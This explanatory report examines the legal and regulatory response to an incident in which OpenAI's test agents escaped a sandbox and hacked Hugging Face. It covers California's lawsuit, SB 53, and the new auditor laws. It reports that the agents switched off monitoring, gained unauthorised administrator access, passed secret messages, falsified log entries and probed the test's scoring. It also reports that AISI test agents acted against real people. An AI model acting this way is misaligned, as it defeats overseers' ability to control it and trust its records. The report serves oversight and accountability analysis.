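OpenAI could also argue that "strict" is puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. "We take safety seriously" is almost certainly puffery, while "no test machine can reach the internet" is a checkable factual claim. "Strict controls" is somewhere in between, and a court would look at the surrounding text. A promise of "constant oversight" in the next sentence would make it more like a factual claim. Deception law therefore gives developers some reason to be vague, while reporting standards such as STREAM are meant to make their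 reports more specific.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FTC Act, Section 5 | California's Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over a safety claim | State attorney general | State attorney general | FTC | State attorney general and some local prosecutors |
| Subject of the statement | Catastrophic risk and the developer's framework | Similar to SB 53 | Anything material to consumers | Any business practice |
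| Is a reasonable, honest mistake a defence? | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Usually none for a first offence | $2,500 per violation |

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta filed a 31-page complaint against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). On the first page, he cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code (the Unfair Competition Law) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. He doesn't cite SB 53 on that page, and news accounts describe no claim under it.

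Bonta challenges several assurances that he says OpenAI gave its customers and the public. According to him, OpenAI claimed that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it had built appropriate safeguards into the whole development of its products. He says it also claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

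Most of his evidence that these assurances were misleading concerns what OpenAI failed to notice. He says the company missed signs in the weeks before the attack, when the escaped agents were allegedly already using other people's computing resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that its agents once gained administrator-level access to its critical systems. According to the Associated Press, he cites an OpenAI report from October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

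These remain allegations, which the complaint makes "based on information and belief". In his press statement, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 hacks. But according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

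The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, or about a third, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If so, this would be a good example of selective reporting, although the missing incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI hasn't given the state enough detail to tell.

Bonta's choice of law makes sense because the Unfair Competition Law has no good-faith exception and isn't limited to catastrophic risk. It also lets a judge order changes to a business, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary relief. In its nuisance claim, California argues that unsafe testing threatens a considerable number of people and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. California could win on that claim even if everything OpenAI said was true.

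The disadvantage is the small penalty. The state wants up to $2,500 from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court can count misleading statements in other ways, such as by how many times the company sent them out. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had distributed so much misleading material. The size of any penalty against OpenAI would therefore depend less on how many agents escaped than on how the judge counts its statements.

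The court orders California is seeking could matter more than the money. Bonk reports that the state wants OpenAI to be made to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property acquired through unfair competition, as well as the profits. The reported list doesn't include a correction of the disputed statements, so even if California wins, readers might have to work out for themselves which of OpenAI's earlier assurances were wrong.

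OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. These steps may persuade a judge that strict orders are unnecessary, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI's statements before July were misleading.

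His other argument, that every major AI lab has the same problem, is probably more persuasive politically than legally, because a company can't usually defend a misleading statement by showing that its competitors are no better. Bonta may act against other labs too. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

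News outlets have reported no later filing in the case. OpenAI will probably ask the court to dismiss at least the nuisance claim, which stretches an old doctrine to cover software testing.

### Why the attack wasn't reportable under SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and most apply only after someone has been hurt.

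| Kind of incident | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

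The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but it has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes the exception to cover OpenAI's test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking and hadn't asked the models to deceive the company. Mission Local, describing an outside report published in late August, says that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow gave his answer before that report came out.

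There is therefore a reasonable argument that the attack was reportable after all. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, and "materially" leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The definition is badly written if neither the office nor the developer can confidently apply it to the year's best-known AI incident.

The office's defence is that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair, since reports of stolen passwords could overwhelm a small office. But when a model breaks out of its test environment, the state needs to know before anyone is hurt. Ziosi also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

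OpenAI now agrees that the law is too narrow. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. The word "could" is an improvement because it would remove the need to wait for harm.

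The proposal still leaves gaps. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, because those don't belong to a third party. It probably wouldn't cover an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which another model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, unless the model had also compromised somebody's confidential information. A simpler rule would make any unauthorised exit from a test environment reportable, with only brief details required for minor cases.

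SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have covered the attack. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have, but he is not neutral. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that Europe's rules did cover the attack but warns that they may miss future incidents.

### The FTC and other states

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC hasn't disclosed which statements or practices it is examining, and an inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

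The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony, so it is the best-placed American body to compare several developers' statements about their tests with their own records. A 2025 case suggests how it might treat a misleading score. The FTC accused the company Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%. The score had a fault familiar from safety reports, in that Workado had built the model to classify academic writing but sold it for much broader use.

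The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It normally negotiates an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. A first case against a frontier developer would therefore probably end in promises about future claims. The order could still be useful if it required the developer to keep evidence for every safety claim it publishes.

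Other states are acting without any special AI statute. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement mistakenly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released". The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive trade practices law, partly over its safety claims. By mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users.

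These cases may establish sooner than SB 53 does what a developer can say about safety. They could also produce conflicting results, because each state has its own law and judges.

### Proving what the developer knew

A case under SB 53 will often depend on what the developer knew. The ban doesn't mention knowledge, but the good-faith exception makes it relevant. The state would need internal messages, alerts and test logs, the kinds of records that Bonta says OpenAI hasn't given him. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office saying OpenAI has left "detailed questions" unanswered. A developer can also weaken such a case by keeping poor records or not looking for problems.

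Ignorance is a weaker defense for OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI told the public that it watched its experiments constantly, its admission that Hugging Face had to alert it is evidence against that statement. OpenAI might reply that it gave the assurance earlier, about weaker models, and that it was accurate then. The date of each statement and whether OpenAI kept repeating it after signs of trouble appeared will matter a good deal. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

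Much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures, which could discourage other companies from being equally open. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly objected that the ban on misleading statements makes it safest for a company to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring transparency reports, but it can't make a developer disclose anything beyond them. Prosecutors could reduce the problem by treating prompt, full disclosure as a strong reason for leniency.

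### Free speech and trade secrets

A developer could argue that SB 53's reporting duties violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has already made the same argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It also argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Sokhansanj expects that companies could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws.

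In the first ruling, in March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, The American Bazaar reports. The decision was preliminary and concerned a modest law, so it doesn't settle whether SB 53 is valid. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI later sued Colorado, in April, over its AI law.

A developer's best precedent is probably a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The court objected to forcing companies to state their views on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same objection to having to assess catastrophic risk, since experts disagree about its size. California could answer that test results, and whether outsiders took part,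 are plain facts. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, so the Fifth Amendment argument against it is weaker than the one against AB 2013.

A ban on misleading statements is much easier to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. OpenAI might argue that a research post or system card isn't commercial speech. But California's Supreme Court read the term broadly in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) and allowed a lawsuit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. A developer's statements about its own testing, aimed partly at customers, look similar.

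### Federal attempts to override state law

An executive order from President Trump's administration directs officials to identify state AI laws that obstruct innovation or conflict with federal policy, and to challenge them, including in court, according to Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws*. The order specifically mentions state rules on algorithmic discrimination, which SB 53 doesn't contain. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to rule the law invalid or Congress to override it.

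A federal law could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with weaker duties, or with none. General bans on deception would be more likely to survive, because they apply to every business and no state wrote them with AI in mind. Bonta's case against OpenAI could then continue. But a developer with no duty to publish its test results could respond by making fewer specific safety claims, leaving less for attorneys general to challenge or for anyone else to check.

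## What powers do licensed private auditors have?

An auditor working inside a developer can check safety claims that the developer never publishes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 to regulate such auditors. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register with the state. SB 813 also lets auditors apply for status as an independent verification organisation (IVO).

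Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires developers to be audited. AB 1405 regulates only the auditors, and SB 813 has a clause stating that it cannot be read as requiring developers to hire one. If a developer hires an auditor, their contract determines what the auditor can see. Neither law gives auditors a right of access to documents, staff or models, or the power to order a correction, impose a penalty or stop a release.

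### Registration for every auditor

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registration applies to "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework would count as a covered audit. Measuring how well a model can hack probably wouldn't count unless it was part of such a check, so METR and SecureBio could probably do most of their current work without registering.

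Getting onto the registry shouldn't be hard. An auditor must give the state its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. AB 1405 requires no examination or minimum experience, although the people assigned to an audit must collectively have the skills to do it.

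The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor can't audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't assess a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
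- Nobody can seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

Accenture has one contract to promote Anthropic's products and another to evaluate its safety work. A regulator that interprets the rules strictly could treat the promotional contract as disqualifying, while a more lenient one could accept separate teams for the two contracts as enough.

The rule on job offers is weaker than in earlier drafts, which barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor could ask the developer for a job right after finishing the audit. The EU's rules for its outside experts have the same gap.

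Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's requirements on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards. This means they don't have to follow two overlapping sets of rules, but those standards were mostly written for financial records, not AI models.

### What the audit report contains and who reads it

AB 1405 requires the report to cover:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
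- the results, with the documents needed to support them
- where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency
- whether the company has put its internal safety standards into practice and kept to them, so far as they fall within the audit's scope
- the limitations of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access
- a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law.

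The list of limitations is the most useful part for judging a safety report. If a developer let an auditor test a model only with its safeguards on, and this left a material gap in the evidence, the auditor would have to record the restriction. Readers could then tell whether an auditor who found no problems had searched thoroughly.

But the law only requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, not to publish it or send it to the state. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. The final text has no such clause, so an auditor's freedom to publish will depend mostly on its contract. A developer could commission several audits, publish the most favorable one and keep the others private.

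An adverse report doesn't oblige the developer to do anything either. The auditor describes a remedy, and the developer decides whether to adopt it. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework violates SB 53, but AB 1405 doesn't require an auditor who finds such a violation to tell the attorney general.

The auditor must keep its report and supporting documents for at least ten years. This could help California's attorney general, who is dissatisfied with OpenAI's response to his subpoena. If an auditor had examined the controls covered by that subpoena, the attorney general could also subpoena the auditor's files, which the developer couldn't lose or edit. The developer might still argue that some of them are legally privileged.

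AB 1405's whistleblower clause stops an auditor from silencing or punishing employees who report that the auditor has broken the law. It does not protect an employee who reports something alarming at the developer if the auditor has broken no law.

The Government Operations Agency, the state body that will run the registry, may investigate complaints about auditors. It may remove an auditor from the registry for any violation and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. The state's accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates complaints about licensed accountants.

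### Designation as an IVO

An IVO is an auditor that the agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. Companies, universities and non-profits can all apply, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must show that it is competent and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

The agency has to consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. A developer may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the developer's control, and it can't depend on the developer for its operations or management.

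These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but an IVO could still earn most of its income from one developer. That could make it reluctant to deliver bad news even if its fee were fixed. The agency could address this in its detailed criteria, because its task under SB 813 also includes considering whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement.

In its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider:

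- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Every IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application. It doesn't have to include the IVO's findings about any developer, so legislators may not learn from it whether developers pass their audits.

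SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of auditor that conducts compliance audits, but another clause lets an organisation register without conducting them. That clause seems intended to admit groups that test models for danger rather than for legal compliance. METR would be an obvious candidate, and the agency's criteria should make clear whether it could apply.

Designation as an IVO gives an auditor no powers beyond those of an ordinary registered auditor, but customers, insurers and courts may take its findings more seriously.

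### When the rules begin

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the IVO criteria and application procedures | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

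The order sets a date of 1 December 2027 for the section of AB 1405 that creates the registry, and 1 May 2027 only for the IVO criteria. The legal analysis on Mondaq gives the registry's date as 1 May in one passage and 1 December in another.

Because the order does not change when the ban takes effect, auditors will be able to register for about 13 months before they have to. During that time, a careful developer could insist on a registered auditor, but using an unregistered one would still be legal.

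### What an audit is worth in court

The concern that an audit could shield a developer from liability comes from the history of SB 813. A 2025 draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so the person harmed could have overturned it with evidence.

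The enacted law has no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If a model deletes a hospital's records and the hospital sues, the developer can tell the jury that it had the model's controls audited. The hospital can reply that the audit was too narrow, took place before a major update, or found the very fault that caused the loss. The jury weighs all of this with the other evidence.

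According to Mondaq's analysis, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also count against a developer. A report under AB 1405 lists deficiencies and, usually, ways to fix them, so a developer that ignored a listed deficiency would have trouble claiming that it didn't know about it. This may put some companies off voluntary audits, particularly those that expect bad results.

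The clause covers only lawsuits that allege harm from developing, modifying or using AI, so it probably wouldn't help a developer accused purely of misleading the public. Even if it did, an audit of the company's controls wouldn't correct inaccurate statements on a launch page.

An informal shield seems more likely. A developer could advertise that a "state-designated" organisation had examined its model, and many customers would take that as official approval. Both laws require the agency to disclaim any endorsement on its website, but customers are much more likely to read the developer's website. The disclaimer would be more effective if developers had to print it wherever they cited an audit.

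### The objection that standards aren't ready

According to Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405, a California bill to create a registry of AI auditors, was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. She warned that a registry without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, answered that business couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI.

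His comparison is a good argument for audits in general but doesn't answer her point, since financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exist, the state will have little basis for faulting a poor auditor unless the agency uses its power to adopt its own professional standards.

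An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that went well beyond it, according to the California State Assembly. The legislature dropped the commission. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs, but it doesn't require one common test for models. Two IVOs could therefore examine the same model by different methods and disagree, and a developer could hire whichever it expected to be more lenient.

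BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. It also feared that people would expect a state-designated auditor even where another form of accountability would work better. It thought legislators should have decided where independent verification was needed before regulating the organisations that might provide it.

The enacted law deals with the first of these objections fairly well. It names no benchmark, lets each IVO propose its own, and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. That flexibility looks sensible given how briefly OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro.

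BSA's prediction about expectations already seems to be coming true. Mondaq's analysis advises investors to ask whether an AI company has had an audit and to follow up if it has no audit record. Many people would consider this a benefit of the law, because it puts pressure on developers without a legal duty. This pressure is a problem only if the audits are bad, which is why the missing standards matter.

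To limit duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to align its rules with existing audit standards where practicable. The agency should also accept audits that a company obtained for similar requirements elsewhere, provided they satisfy California's. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that backed both bills, called them complementary parts of one framework. Mondaq's analysis mentions ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, as one possible source of reusable work. Accepting too much of this work is risky, though, because a company can have well-run procedures and still publish a misleading test score.

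### What the experts recommended in November 2026

In the September order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on stronger laws. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the ideas, including an emergency "kill switch", had been in a bill he vetoed two years earlier. He changed his position after the hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

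Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts: Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who both held senior White House posts, and the professors Rob Reich and Gillian Hadfield. Its proposals would make California's voluntary system compulsory. According to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

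Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess large developers continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise.

| | California's laws now | November 2026 recommendations |
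|---|---|---|
| Must a developer be audited? | No | Yes, at every stage |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | Usually the developer | The developer, with a surcharge for the state |
| Who must receive the findings? | The developer | State regulators |
| What can follow a bad finding? | The developer decides, unless a prosecutor learns of it | The state can enforce its standards and, in an emergency, order a shutdown |

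Sending unredacted findings to the state may be the most important change. A developer could no longer keep an adverse report to itself, and the attorney general could much more easily prove what the developer knew. The public might still see very little, since a regulator can keep a report confidential.

The report suggests only that California consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire their own. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR takes no payment from those companies, so in its case the pressure comes from needing their permission to test. Changing who pays wouldn't remove that pressure, but a legal right of access would, as long as the developer couldn't choose a friendlier auditor next time.

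The proposed surcharge on audit fees is harder to defend. It would help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service, rather than audits. At an illustrative rate of 10%, the surcharge on a $1 million AAL-2 audit would raise $100,000. That would buy very little computing power, and the surcharge would make audits slightly more expensive when the state wants more of them.

State officials, not auditors, would have the power to shut down a model. Officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases in which the company refuses to act. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that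 removed the threat, lift the order when the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

Auditors would play a supporting role in this. Developers would need to show that they could shut down their models, and the September order raised the question of whether IVOs should check this continuously. The check is worthwhile because agents inside OpenAI have already been able to switch off monitoring. A shutdown control that a model can disable is useless in an emergency, and a developer's written assurance wouldn't reveal that weakness.

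The report covers only catastrophic risk, so the compulsory audits would be about as narrow as SB 53's ban on misleading statements. However, the experts argue that trained auditors could later take on other harms.

None of this is law, but California legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the Assembly speaker has promised to make AI safety a priority, and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention compulsory audits, which would probably take longer to set up.

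Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027. If they can, even the faster timetable is too slow, because the agency could publish its IVO criteria on 1 May and still have no designated auditors by that summer.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a federal proposal

Illinois has already made audits compulsory for the developers covered by its SB 315, which requires them every year from 2028. In California, developers can decline to be audited. Yearly audits are slow for this industry, since a developer could release several models between audits. The continuous assessment that California's experts want would handle this better but cost more.

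The Illinois law may also give California's auditors their first steady work. A firm that registers in California or becomes an IVO would have a credential to show developers that need an Illinois audit. California could accept the same audit if it met California's own criteria. However, California's ban on unregistered auditors won't yet apply in 2028.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal in Congress and gives auditors no powers unless it passes. Wiblin expects that federal rules as strong as California's would have to survive a presidential veto, and he doesn't think Congress has the votes for that yet. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to California's rules than Congress, which he considers unlikely to override them with weaker ones soon.

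## What can evaluators achieve without legal powers?

Until audits are compulsory, evaluators can see a developer's unreleased models and internal records only if the developer agrees. Even so, they have found faults that developers missed, got some fixed, and told the public a good deal about the Hugging Face attack. But the developer chooses which questions they can investigate and usually has a say in what they publish.

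### How voluntary access works

The evaluator and the developer sign an agreement that sets the scope, access, dates and publication rules. The developer then supplies the model and sometimes documents, data and conversations with staff. Before the evaluator publishes anything, the developer normally reads the draft and can remove confidential information. In some cases the developer gets the full report and the public gets a summary.

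Outside evaluators usually have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its GPT-6 Astra assessment and had four working days for it, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, which he says lets them almost dictate terms. An evaluator that rejects bad terms gets no access, and the developer can approach a less demanding evaluator.

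State institutes also depend on developers for access to models. In 2024 a committee of British MPs was concerned about reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) couldn't get some models before release, although developers had agreed at a November 2023 summit to provide them, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. In January 2025 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Twenty months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* still described AISI as having no statutory power. AISI has again received major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises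 greater safeguards*, but the developers could stop providing them.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), also tests models by agreement with developers. It signed its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. This implies that AISI gets about $80 million, which is still very little compared with what any frontier developer spends.

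Developers have some reason to be careful about which evaluators can access their models. METR (2026) noticed a jump in model use that didn't come from any of its evaluations, and traced it to a researcher's compromised personal server and a stolen API key. It revoked the researcher's access, told the AI company concerned, and tightened its rules on keeping credentials off private machines. A security consultant checked its findings.

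AISI had a more serious failure. It tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what an attacker could do with them. On 28 July 2026 its security team spotted unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this itself and later published an update on its security changes. But an institute that asks for dangerous models with safeguards off has to show that it can contain them, and this incident gives a reluctant developer a decent argument for refusing access.

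### The Hugging Face investigation

As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail about the July attack. It also didn't have to let outsiders investigate, but on 29 July it agreed to an investigation by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms they worked under.

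The three investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

The evaluators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth in six days to analyse the data on one incident. That amount equals 4% of the American centre's annual budget. Credits used up on an investigation give evaluators little reason to favour the company, but few non-profits could afford the same work without them.

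Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. There is no sign that this affected the findings, but a stricter conflict rule would require investigators to disclose such ties in the report itself.

The investigators got much better data by pointing out what was missing. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method could have missed agents that helped the attackers without attacking anything themselves. After the investigators noted the limits of the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together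 contained about 1,300 transcripts.

They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had small gaps. An evaluator that can't seize records can at least run checks like this on the records it gets.

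OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. It published its own 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the 91-page outside report by Wijk and colleagues, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's account covered a longer period, including events before and after the attack. Wijk and colleagues examined in more detail how the agents cooperated. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

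The investigators' finding about motive is probably their most useful. The agents seemed to want to learn how the test was scored more than to steal its answers. A developer that assumed the agents wanted the answers might respond by guarding them better, and the same thing could happen again. The investigators also estimated that agents had falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for any auditor who relies on a developer's logs.

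The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. They say the agents were often unreliable, and they could only spot-check the results. An outside team would ideally use another company's model for at least part of this work, although OpenAI might not want to send the transcripts to a competitor.

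METR has separately described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares those requirements with what OpenAI provided.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated |
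| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without some of the data, to find the cause | Outside the scope |

The scope also excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nor could the investigators assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they confirmed none of its claims. Much of California's later lawsuit concerns these excluded subjects. Readers can learn a lot from the investigation about what the agents did, but very little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

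OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. But they could tell readers whether anything important was missing, and a statement at the front says that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

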